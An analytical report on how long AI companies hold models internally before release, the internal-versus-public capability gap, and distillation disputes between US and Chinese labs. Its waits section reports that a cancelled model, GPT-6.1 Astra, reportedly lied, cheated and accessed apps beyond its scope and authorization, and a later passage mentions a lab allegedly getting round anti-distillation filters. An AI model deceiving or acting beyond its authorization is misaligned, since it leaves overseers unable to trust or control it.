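The first firm date for GPT-6 Astra is 7 August 2026, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of risk from the unreleased model. OpenAI gave selected organisations access on 3 September and planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI held Astra for at least four weeks before release, since it must have had the model for some time before it could assess the risk.

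### Waits without an end date

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI said the model had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its paid ChatGPT plans and through its API (the-geek.ru, *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*).

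The public got a successor about seven weeks after the cancellation became known, and two to seven weeks later than OpenAI had intended. The successor is probably at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case it ends the wait for that level of capability. But OpenAI may have given up some capability to make the model follow its instructions, and it has published no score for the cancelled version.

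OpenAI has held the model behind its recent mathematics for longer. On 1 September 2026, it set the model to work on the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Four days later the model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI attributes the attempt partly to a "step change in performance of our internal model" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*), so staff must have noticed the improvement before 1 September.

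OpenAI therefore already had this model two days before it began to release GPT-6 Astra. The company considered it "significantly more capable" than Astra, according to *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) from the news aggregator ClawBeat. If so, OpenAI's new flagship was behind the internal frontier at launch, and counting the days Astra spent in testing would not measure that gap.

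On 6 October OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. It wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. On 26 October it credited a result in mathematical physics to one of its "unreleased models", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If this was the same model, it had by then gone unreleased for at least 55 days.

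Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public on 29 November, which would mean it had been held for at least 89 days. The article mostly recounts events from early October, so it is weaker evidence of the model's status in November than its date suggests.

Two further waits have no clear end. One is for a public model as good as Anthropic's Model 2, which was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 in general ability. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, may be that good, but Anthropic has not published a comparison that would settle this.

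In August 2025, AI Frontiers expected OpenAI's olympiad model to stay unreleased "for months". The model had no product name, so outsiders can't easily tell when that wait ended. A later public model may have used the same methods without being the same model.

### How far ahead the withheld models were

A long delay matters more if the withheld model is much better than what the public can use. Only some of the cases allow the two to be compared on the same test.

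| Withheld model | Compared with | Measure | Difference | General or specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, versions of November 2023 and January 2024 | ECI | 8 to 12 points | General |
| o3 | o1 | ECI | 4.4 points | General, strongest in reasoning |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | – | Olympiad problems | Gold-medal level, no public model's score for comparison | Shown only in mathematics |
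| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours against about 12 | General |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | – | – | No ECI score | Specialised, judging by its name |
| Model 2 | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.5 points | General, strongest in AI research |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% against 30.2% | General |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | None published | "Major improvement" expected | General |
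| OpenAI's mathematics model | GPT-6 Astra | None published | "Significantly more capable" | Shown only on proofs |

At a rate of about 15 ECI points a year, o3's lead over o1 equals three and a half months of progress, almost exactly how long the public waited for o3. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo was larger, but that comparison is rough because both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ECI scores came out after GPT-4.

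METR's time horizon, like Lyptus's measure, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The result for Mythos Preview sets only a lower limit on the model's lead, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Astra and Claude Opus 5 using the same standard setup. Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5, which had been on sale since July. A gap on one new benchmark can greatly overstate the gap in general ability, because scores on a new benchmark often rise steeply once models begin to solve it.

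People have to judge the mathematics model by what it produced. The Navier–Stokes proof is impressive but hard to use as a measure of the model, because OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents on it for 88 hours, at a cost ClawBeat puts in the millions of dollars. No customer runs GPT-6 Astra on that scale, so part of the difference in results comes from the computing budget.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on the problem for almost a year with publicly available models, also allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Infobae. If the allegation is true, the proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do on its own.

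The October manuscripts are a fairer test because the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can pay for. The difference there is more likely to come from the model than from extra computation. But OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's results on the same problems, which would show how far apart the two models are.

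OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. It revised 14 others and had computer-checked versions of only about 42% of the main results. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

It is unclear whether this model is general. The 26 October results went beyond mathematics. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that they include a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption in computer science about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. The physics result proves that a theory physicists already use is mathematically sound.

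All of these results are proofs, however, and a model could be far ahead at proofs but ordinary at office work or long programming jobs. Outsiders also can't fully check the physics result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. On 10 November the five said they were satisfied, although they do not claim to understand all of it.

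### Systems without a score

Measures of the frontier can miss some systems. Google's AI co-mathematician, for example, has no ECI score from Epoch AI, so it can't raise the closed frontier in lag calculations based on those scores, however good it is.

Unreleased models usually have no score from Epoch AI because outsiders can't run the benchmarks that a score requires. The "Unreleased" label alone doesn't rule out a score, though. Epoch AI marks Llama 2-34B, a Meta model from 2023, as unreleased but gives it 104.3 points. The label also isn't wholly reliable. Epoch AI applies it to Grok 4 Heavy, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, but describes the model as a web app in the same row.

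Claude Mythos Preview is a more important case, since it was probably the strongest general model in existence during part of Epoch AI's study period. Even so, it appears to have made little or no difference to the published average. Among only the publicly available models in the table, the daily gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one averaged 8.1 points from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with the 8 points Epoch AI reports.

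If Mythos Preview had been counted from early April with a hypothetical score five points above GPT-5.5 Pro's, the average would have risen to about 10. Either Epoch AI left the model out or its score was barely higher than GPT-5.5 Pro's.

For the same reason, an average gap of 8 points is a gap to the public frontier. In April and May 2026, the gap to the best existing model was larger by Mythos Preview's lead over the public frontier.

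### The cases outsiders hear about

The nine cases are not a random sample of the models companies have held back. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's judgement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Most public information comes from announcements, and a company is more likely to announce a gold medal or a famous proof than a model that helps its staff with routine work. The known cases therefore probably exaggerate how far ahead a typical withheld model is, and they undercount the models that companies have withheld.

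Companies also choose which results to show from a single model. OpenAI published its mathematics model's successes in detail but gave only statistics about the failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model could not solve.

Measuring the delay from a model's announcement also understates it, because this leaves out any time the company held the model beforehand. GPT-4's delay would be zero by this method, since OpenAI announced and released it at the same time. The actual six-month delay is known only from the system card.

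Leaks and risk reports have the opposite effect. They reveal models that a company is holding on a particular day, so a model held longer is more likely to be revealed. Suppose a company holds nine models for one month each and a tenth for a year. A leak that reveals one withheld model on a random day has a 57% chance of revealing the tenth, because that model accounts for 12 of the 21 months of waiting. Model 2 became known through a risk report covering a fixed period, and this effect may be one reason why the report revealed a model without a release date.

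Nobody outside the companies knows how large each of these distortions is, so we can't assume they cancel out. Documents that companies have to write for every release, such as system cards, give more reliable dates because they also cover unremarkable models.

### Why an average of completed delays is too short

An average of completed delays leaves out models that a company has not yet released or will never release, because those delays have no final length. In the case table, the average would include four models and omit five, including the mathematics model.

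Suppose a company builds ten models. It releases six after two months each and is still holding the other four after six months. The average delay for the released models is two months. But if the company released the other four now, the average for all ten would be 3.6 months, and it will be longer if the company keeps holding them.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each unfinished case as "at least this long" instead of throwing it away. It estimates the share of cases still open after time *t* as

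*S*(*t*) = product over all release times *tᵢ* ≤ *t* of (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

where *dᵢ* is the number of models released at time *tᵢ* and *nᵢ* is the number still waiting just before it. In the example, the only releases come at two months, so *S* falls to 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 and stays there. The correct description is that 40% of the models wait longer than six months, which the two-month average hides. Applying the method to the nine real cases would give a precise-looking answer with little meaning, because of the way those cases became known.

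Companies have long left some models unreleased. Epoch AI's table still lists Google's GLaM and PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, all from 2021 and 2022, as unreleased. A study of delays between completion and launch would omit these models because they have no launch date.

Measuring the delay for a level of capability rather than for a product avoids this problem. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as good as the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay is about seven weeks instead of infinite. However, this method requires scores for cancelled models, which companies have mostly not published.

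### Evidence for short delays

OpenAI's release dates are the best evidence that the company doesn't normally hold finished models for half a year. It released six numbered models in 259 days, according to Epoch AI's table.

| Model | Released | Days since the previous one | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.7 |
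| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.2 |

Anthropic kept a similar pace. It released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 70 days after that.

Frequent releases don't prove short delays by themselves, because a company could finish a model every two months and hold each for a year. It would then have a large stock of unreleased models. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the size of that stock:

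average number of models waiting = releases per day × average delay in days

OpenAI released a model every 52 days on average. If it had held each one for six months before release, it would have had three or four finished models waiting at any time, each better than the last. A three-month delay would have meant one or two, and a six-week delay about one.

A stock of three or four unreleased models is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI behaved. With a six-month delay, it would already have had GPT-5.4 in September 2025. Yet two months later it released GPT-5.1, which scored no higher than GPT-5, and then let Google take the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI responded 23 days later with GPT-5.2, which was ahead by only 0.3 points. If OpenAI had had a model scoring 156 points ready to sell, it would probably have released it. It might still have held back a model that was too expensive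 to run for customers, so this argument limits the delay only for models it could have sold.

The few direct dates are consistent with this. The documents on o1 support a delay of one to two months, and GPT-6 Astra was held for at least four weeks. Pistillo adds that staff used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before release, but gives no dates for either.

AI Frontiers claims that every major model "spends months" inside its company before public release. Two or three months of testing would fit that description, but the article gives no dates to support the general claim.

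### A range for ordinary releases

For an ordinary release, where the company finishes a model, tests it and sells it as planned, one to three months is a defensible estimate of the delay. The lower end comes from o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Their dates give minimum delays, so a typical delay is unlikely to be much shorter than a month. The upper end is less certain because it is inferred from OpenAI's behaviour. Competition and the pace of releases make a standing delay of more than about three months implausible for OpenAI in 2025 and 2026.

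The range may not hold for every developer. None of the dated cases involves a Google flagship model, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first public model to pass Kimi K2.6's level. Adding one to three months to Kimi K2.6's public lag of five months therefore assumes that Google holds its models for about as long before release as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

GPT-4 and o3 took longer to reach the public, at about six months and nearly four months respectively. Each was a large step up from what OpenAI was selling, and OpenAI announced o3 well before it was ready to sell the model. These cases show that an unusually large advance can take longer to release, even when the company intends to sell it from the start.

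No average describes the other exceptions, so they need a separate account. Mythos Preview went to selected customers first, and a weaker version reached the public after 10 to 14 weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but its successor did within two months. OpenAI has held its mathematics model for at least eight weeks and perhaps more than twelve, and Anthropic never intended to sell Model 2. For these last two models, only a minimum holding time is justified.

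Such exceptions are common enough to overlap. On every day from 15 July to 26 October 2026, there was probably at least one documented model that its developer rated above everything it sold. These were Model 2 at first, then also GPT-6 Astra, and from 1 September the mathematics model. The internal frontier can therefore stay above the public one almost all the time, even if each ordinary release takes only a month or two.

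## Why the gap between internal and public models widens or narrows

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 for sale in April 2026 but kept its mathematics model internal that autumn. A company with a better model than the one it sells has reasons to release it and reasons to withhold it. How strong those reasons are depends on what the model can do, what it costs to run and how close the nearest rival is.

### Reasons to withhold

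Safety testing delays every release, because testers need a nearly finished model and any problem they find can require more training, new filters and another round of tests. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended. For Claude Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Testing may not have taken up all of that time. Testing can also stop a release altogether, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

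Security limits apply to particular abilities rather than whole models. If a company sells a model with strong hacking skills to everyone, criminals can buy it too, which is why Fable 5's filters pass cybersecurity work to an older model. The pressure to add such limits grows as models become more dangerous.

Selling access also lets rivals distil a model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company could prevent this by keeping its model in-house, but it has less reason to do so the better it can block the copying. Anthropic has mostly tried to block it. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company uses a two-stage classifier to catch attempts to extract Claude's reasoning,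 and it bans or caps persistent abusers. Anthropic says it has lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result.

A company can also release a model but limit what rivals can do with it. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with hidden safeguards against distillation and work on frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that flagged requests now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. The public gets an older model for those requests, so the gap between internal and public models can stay open for AI research even when a company releases its new model.

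Large models are also expensive to serve because each answer takes more chips, which the company can't use for training or experiments in the meantime. Capacity seems to limit sales, since Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more computing power from SpaceX. Companies often respond by selling a smaller model. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

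Finally, companies have an incentive to keep models that speed up AI research away from rivals. AI Frontiers expects this incentive to grow as models approach human level at technical work. Anthropic's Model 2 may be an example. But a company can sell a model while also using it for research, so it gains only two things by withholding the model: the chips that customers would have used and whatever advantage comes from rivals not having it. That advantage is probably small for a model as close to its predecessor as Model 2.

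### Reasons to release

Revenue is the most obvious reason to release a model. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, most of which depends on customers believing that Claude is better than the alternatives. Open-weight models make that belief harder to sustain. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they can set the price without winning market share. If a closed company's best public model is only slightly better than a free one, customers won't pay much more for it. The closer open-weight models get to that public model, the more revenue the company loses by keeping its best model off the market.

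Competition between closed companies has a similar effect, because a withheld model loses its commercial value once a rival sells something as good. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since coding agents took off in 2025, down from every 120 days in the previous period, when reasoning models were new, and every 213 days in the years of early scaling.

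Companies also need investors, who want to see sales grow. Patience reports that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, showed investors revenue that was still growing fast but more slowly than before. This gives the company good reason to launch something new. Meta is under less of this pressure. It released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 and published the weights of another model three days later. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either.

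There is less evidence on recruitment. Good researchers are scarce, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. A widely praised public model presumably helps attract researchers. A company has to let customers use a model to earn revenue from it, but it can impress recruits and investors by showing the model's results without giving anyone access, as OpenAI did with its mathematical manuscripts.

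### What AI researchers expect

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers how companies would weigh these reasons. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. The others came from universities, other companies and nonprofits.

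The interviewers asked participants whether organisations would publicly deploy AI models that could significantly accelerate AI research, or keep them internal. Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public deployment, and six expected a mixture or thought it would depend on the company or on government action. In a mixture, a company might, for example, sell weaker versions and keep the full model internal.

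The table shows how many of the interviews contained each reason.

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the model would help competitors | Withholding | 12 |
| Computing power is worth more in the company's own research | Withholding | 10 |
| Others could misuse, copy or distil the model | Withholding | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Governments would step in | Release | 7 |
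| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers know valuable uses that the company doesn't | Release | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | Release | 3 |

A former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, more than most customers would pay for the same computing. A startup founder thought people overestimate how likely companies are to keep their models secret, because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue to do so. These arguments conflict only if internal research can't bring in money soon enough to satisfy investors.

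The study is more useful for these arguments than for its percentages. The sample wasn't random, and 10 of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Even in a random sample of 20, an even split would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Claude sorted the interviews into positions, and only one researcher developed the categories of reasons, so nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The interview guide also put questions about *AI 2027* and an intelligence explosion before those about deployment, which may have led participants to think about secrecy.

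The abstract gives a higher count than the main text, with 17 of the 25 interviewees expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The interviews also took place before Mythos Preview, Model 2 and most of the other recent cases, so they record what some well-placed people expected a year earlier of models that did not yet exist.

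### Whether withholding slows open-weight developers

A company may withhold a model to slow its followers. Whether this works depends on how those followers make progress, and two extreme cases show the range of possible effects.

In the first case, open-weight developers rely on learning from the outputs of public closed models, so they can't start to match a capability until they can buy access to a model that has it. They then need four months to match it. In the second case, they advance independently and reach each level six months after the leading company does internally, regardless of which models that company sells.

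Suppose the leader starts using a model internally on 1 January and starts selling it on 1 March. Both kinds of follower publish an equally good model on 1 July, so the public lag is four months and the internal lag is six. If the leader instead waits until 1 June to start selling, the dependent follower publishes on 1 October, while the independent one still publishes on 1 July.

| Release delay | Dependent followers: public lag | Dependent followers: internal lag | Independent followers: public lag | Independent followers: internal lag |
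|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 4 months | 9 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 8 months | 4 months | 12 months | −2 months | 6 months |

If open-weight developers depend on public releases to catch up, each month that a lab delays releasing a model adds a month to their lag behind the internal frontier and leaves their lag behind the public frontier unchanged. If they progress independently, each month of delay instead shortens the public lag by a month, and the internal lag stays the same. A public lag of −2 months means that open-weight models would reach the level two months before any closed model on sale did.

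Published lag figures would mislead when a leading developer withholds its newest models. If followers depend on its public models, the published lag could stay at four months while their lag behind its internal models grows, so withholding extends the developer's lead. If followers progress independently, the published lag could fall to one month and look like catching up, even though they are no closer to the internal models. The developer would then lose sales without extending its lead.

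Real followers probably lie somewhere in between. If *s* is the share of each extra month of delay that followers lose, and *D* is the delay in months, then in this example:

- internal lag = 6 + *s*(*D* − 2)
- public lag = 4 − (1 − *s*)(*D* − 2)

The value of *s* is 1 for dependent followers and 0 for independent ones. If *s* is ½ and the delay is five months, the internal lag is 7.5 months and the public lag is 2.5 months.

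One way to estimate *s* is to compare capability levels that companies held back for different lengths of time. The public lag should be the same at every level if followers are dependent, and a month shorter for each extra month of delay if they are independent. The few documented levels fit neither pattern. OpenAI had o1-preview for at least five or six weeks before release, o3 for nearly four months and GPT-4 for about seven months. Open-weight models caught up with the public versions after roughly 4, 9 and 14 months, although the counting rules differ slightly. The lag rises with the delay, probably because a large advance takes longer both to release and to copy, so these three cases can't be used to estimate *s*.

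The order in which abilities appear would be better evidence of whether open-weight developers learn from closed models. If an open-weight model reached a level that no closed company had yet sold, its developer can't have learned that ability from a public model. Cybersecurity is a useful test because closed companies filter it more heavily than most fields. If open-weight models kept improving there as fast as elsewhere, that would suggest their developers weren't relying on closed models, unless they were getting round the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did get round them, distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3.

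A follower can also learn from a leader without using its models. Epoch AI says ideas can spread through researchers' gossip, staff who change employers and published clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Knowing that something is possible may persuade rivals to try it, and OpenAI's published proofs show them what is possible while the model stays private. A release delay doesn't slow these followers much, so they would look independent in the lag data even though they owe a lot to the leader.

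### What is known about distillation

The main evidence for dependence is distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is consistent with dependence and suggests that MiniMax valued learning from the newest model.

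Other accusations followed the same pattern:

- OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' capabilities, as reported by Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*
- In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen, and argued that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, describe the letter, which Reuters had seen.
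- US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).
- On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American distillation allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. Moonshot has denied building its models this way, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

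Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and cites distillation as an argument for them. The Chinese replies appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Unlike ordinary distillation, the disputed campaigns also broke the American companies' terms of use, so the ministry doesn't answer the specific accusations by saying that the technique is common.

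No one disputes that some Chinese models are trained on the output of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In one example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (Mediafax, *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*). This project was far smaller than the campaigns the American companies describe, and it is weak evidence of how Alibaba or Moonshot build their flagship models.

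It is much harder to establish how much distillation helps. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify its role in China's AI sector, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage has said the subject lacks good analysis. The available estimates are rough. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where developers add such data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference.

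Epoch AI's essay comes closest to measuring the benefit of distillation. It weakly suggests that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of five, a developer with a tenfold disadvantage would still have a twofold one.

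The benefit also varies by task and by the size of the student model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. The token counts and compute savings do not translate directly into months of lag, and Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure the effect as a time gap.

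He also expects the effect to shrink. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, which he wrote as natolambert in August 2026, he explained that developers mainly use a teacher's answers early in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. They then use extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

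He adds that the best teacher is often not the strongest model, and that Fable 5 probably came too late to influence Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. If developers learn mostly from older or smaller models, withholding the newest one won't slow them much. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that distillation also often passes through several intermediate models and datasets, which blurs the original teacher's effect.

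Later reporting suggests that trailing labs can quickly make use of a new frontier model's outputs to train their own. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* describes claims by The Information's unnamed sources that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs. DeepSeek launched its updated model 44 days after OpenAI began to release Astra, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after 62 days. If the claims are true, the companies had little time to collect the outputs and train on them. But no published logs or training data confirm the claims, and similar answers alone don't prove that one model was trained on another's outputs.

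Anthropic's new defences could have provided a cleaner test. In October 2026, the company said the defences had cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a similar fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. If Chinese developers depended on Claude, their next models should fall behind.

However, IBTimes UK reports that the restrictions pushed them towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Stable progress after October would therefore show that they could do without Claude, but they might still depend on other closed models. Testing whether they need any closed models would require OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to block distillation at about the same time.

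Even a 99% cut may leave enough tokens to be useful. A 90% cut to Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens would leave 15 to 40 billion, about as many as Olmo 3 used. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. These figures are only a rough guide, because Anthropic's percentages may not use the February campaigns as their baseline.

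On this evidence, open-weight developers depend partly on distilling the leading companies' models. Distillation saves them computing power and helps them enter new fields, but much of their progress comes from their own training and research. If one company delays a release by an extra month, the internal lag probably grows by less than a month, especially while rivals still sell comparable models. The effect would be larger if every leading company withheld its best models at once.

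### A gap that moves in cycles

The lag can also change for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm whose products include a model of Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances, describe a gap that moves in cycles. A closed company makes a research advance, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, reproduce it, and close the gap until the next advance.

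Cloutier and colleagues count three eras, test each with its own benchmarks, and conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each era. In the early scaling era, Meta's Llama-2-70B started 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on their combined score, and open-weight models passed that level with Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, the first serious open-weight challenger was 12 points behind, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

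Two halvings are little evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which tests are chosen. On Epoch AI's index, the original R1 had passed o1-preview after 4.3 months. If that figure is used for the reasoning era, the next era shows no halving. Cloutier and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on their combined score, but their own staff still prefer Fable 5.

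They consider the objection that longer safety testing at closed companies makes open-weight models look faster, as it would if followers were independent. They reply that such delays are nothing new, citing GPT-4's 218 days and Mythos's 114. These examples show that long waits existed earlier, but they don't settle the question for the latest era. Lags in that era are measured from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the wait for Mythos doesn't show how long Anthropic and OpenAI held those two models.

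Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes a gap that resets with every release cycle. In its analysis of METR's data, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long, a lead of 4.4 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Under the cyclical account, however, a new closed model would jump ahead before then.

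Open-weight models catch up with the public frontier and fall behind again in cycles, which makes it harder to tell from the public lag whether closed companies have changed how long they hold models back. If the lag falls from eight months to four, closed companies may be holding models back for longer, or open-weight developers may be near the end of a catch-up phase. Comparing the same stage of successive cycles would help, but there have been only three so far.

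## What outsiders can learn about unreleased models

The public lag alone can't show whether closed companies are holding models back for longer. Measuring the internal lag directly requires three pieces of information about an unreleased model: the date staff began using it, its score on a test that open-weight models also take, and enough detail about its skills to tell whether it is general or specialised. The lag runs from that date to the release of the first open-weight model that matches the score. Without the detail about skills, a lead in one field, such as OpenAI's in mathematics, can be mistaken for a general lead.

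No public source supplies all three for Model 2 or for OpenAI's mathematics model. The table shows what each kind of source usually provides. "Latest date" means the source shows only that the model existed by a certain day.

| Source | Start of internal use | Score comparable with open-weight models | General or specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Sometimes, roughly | Usually | Usually |
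| Company risk reports | Latest date | Seldom | Partly |
| Tests by METR and AISI | Latest date | Yes, if published | Partly |
| Companies' figures on internal AI use | No | No | No |
| Incident disclosures | Latest date | No | No |
| Staff accounts | Occasionally | No | Seldom |

### What companies publish about themselves

A system card normally comes out with the model it describes, so outsiders learn of any earlier internal use only then. Mythos Preview was an exception. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for it before release, including a large jump in hacking ability.

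Small differences in wording can sometimes narrow down when a model was finished. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained". By 15 July the company had a somewhat more capable model, Model 2. If the June statement was accurate when Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic finished Model 2 within the next 36 days. Staff could have used a snapshot earlier, since Anthropic may not count a model as trained until it is finished.

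If Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is as good as Model 2, the public waited roughly 48 to 84 days for that level, which is an ordinary delay. Anthropic's system card for the release described the new models' cyber capabilities as the strongest "of any model we have released". That claim excludes Model 2, so it provides no evidence about the internal frontier.

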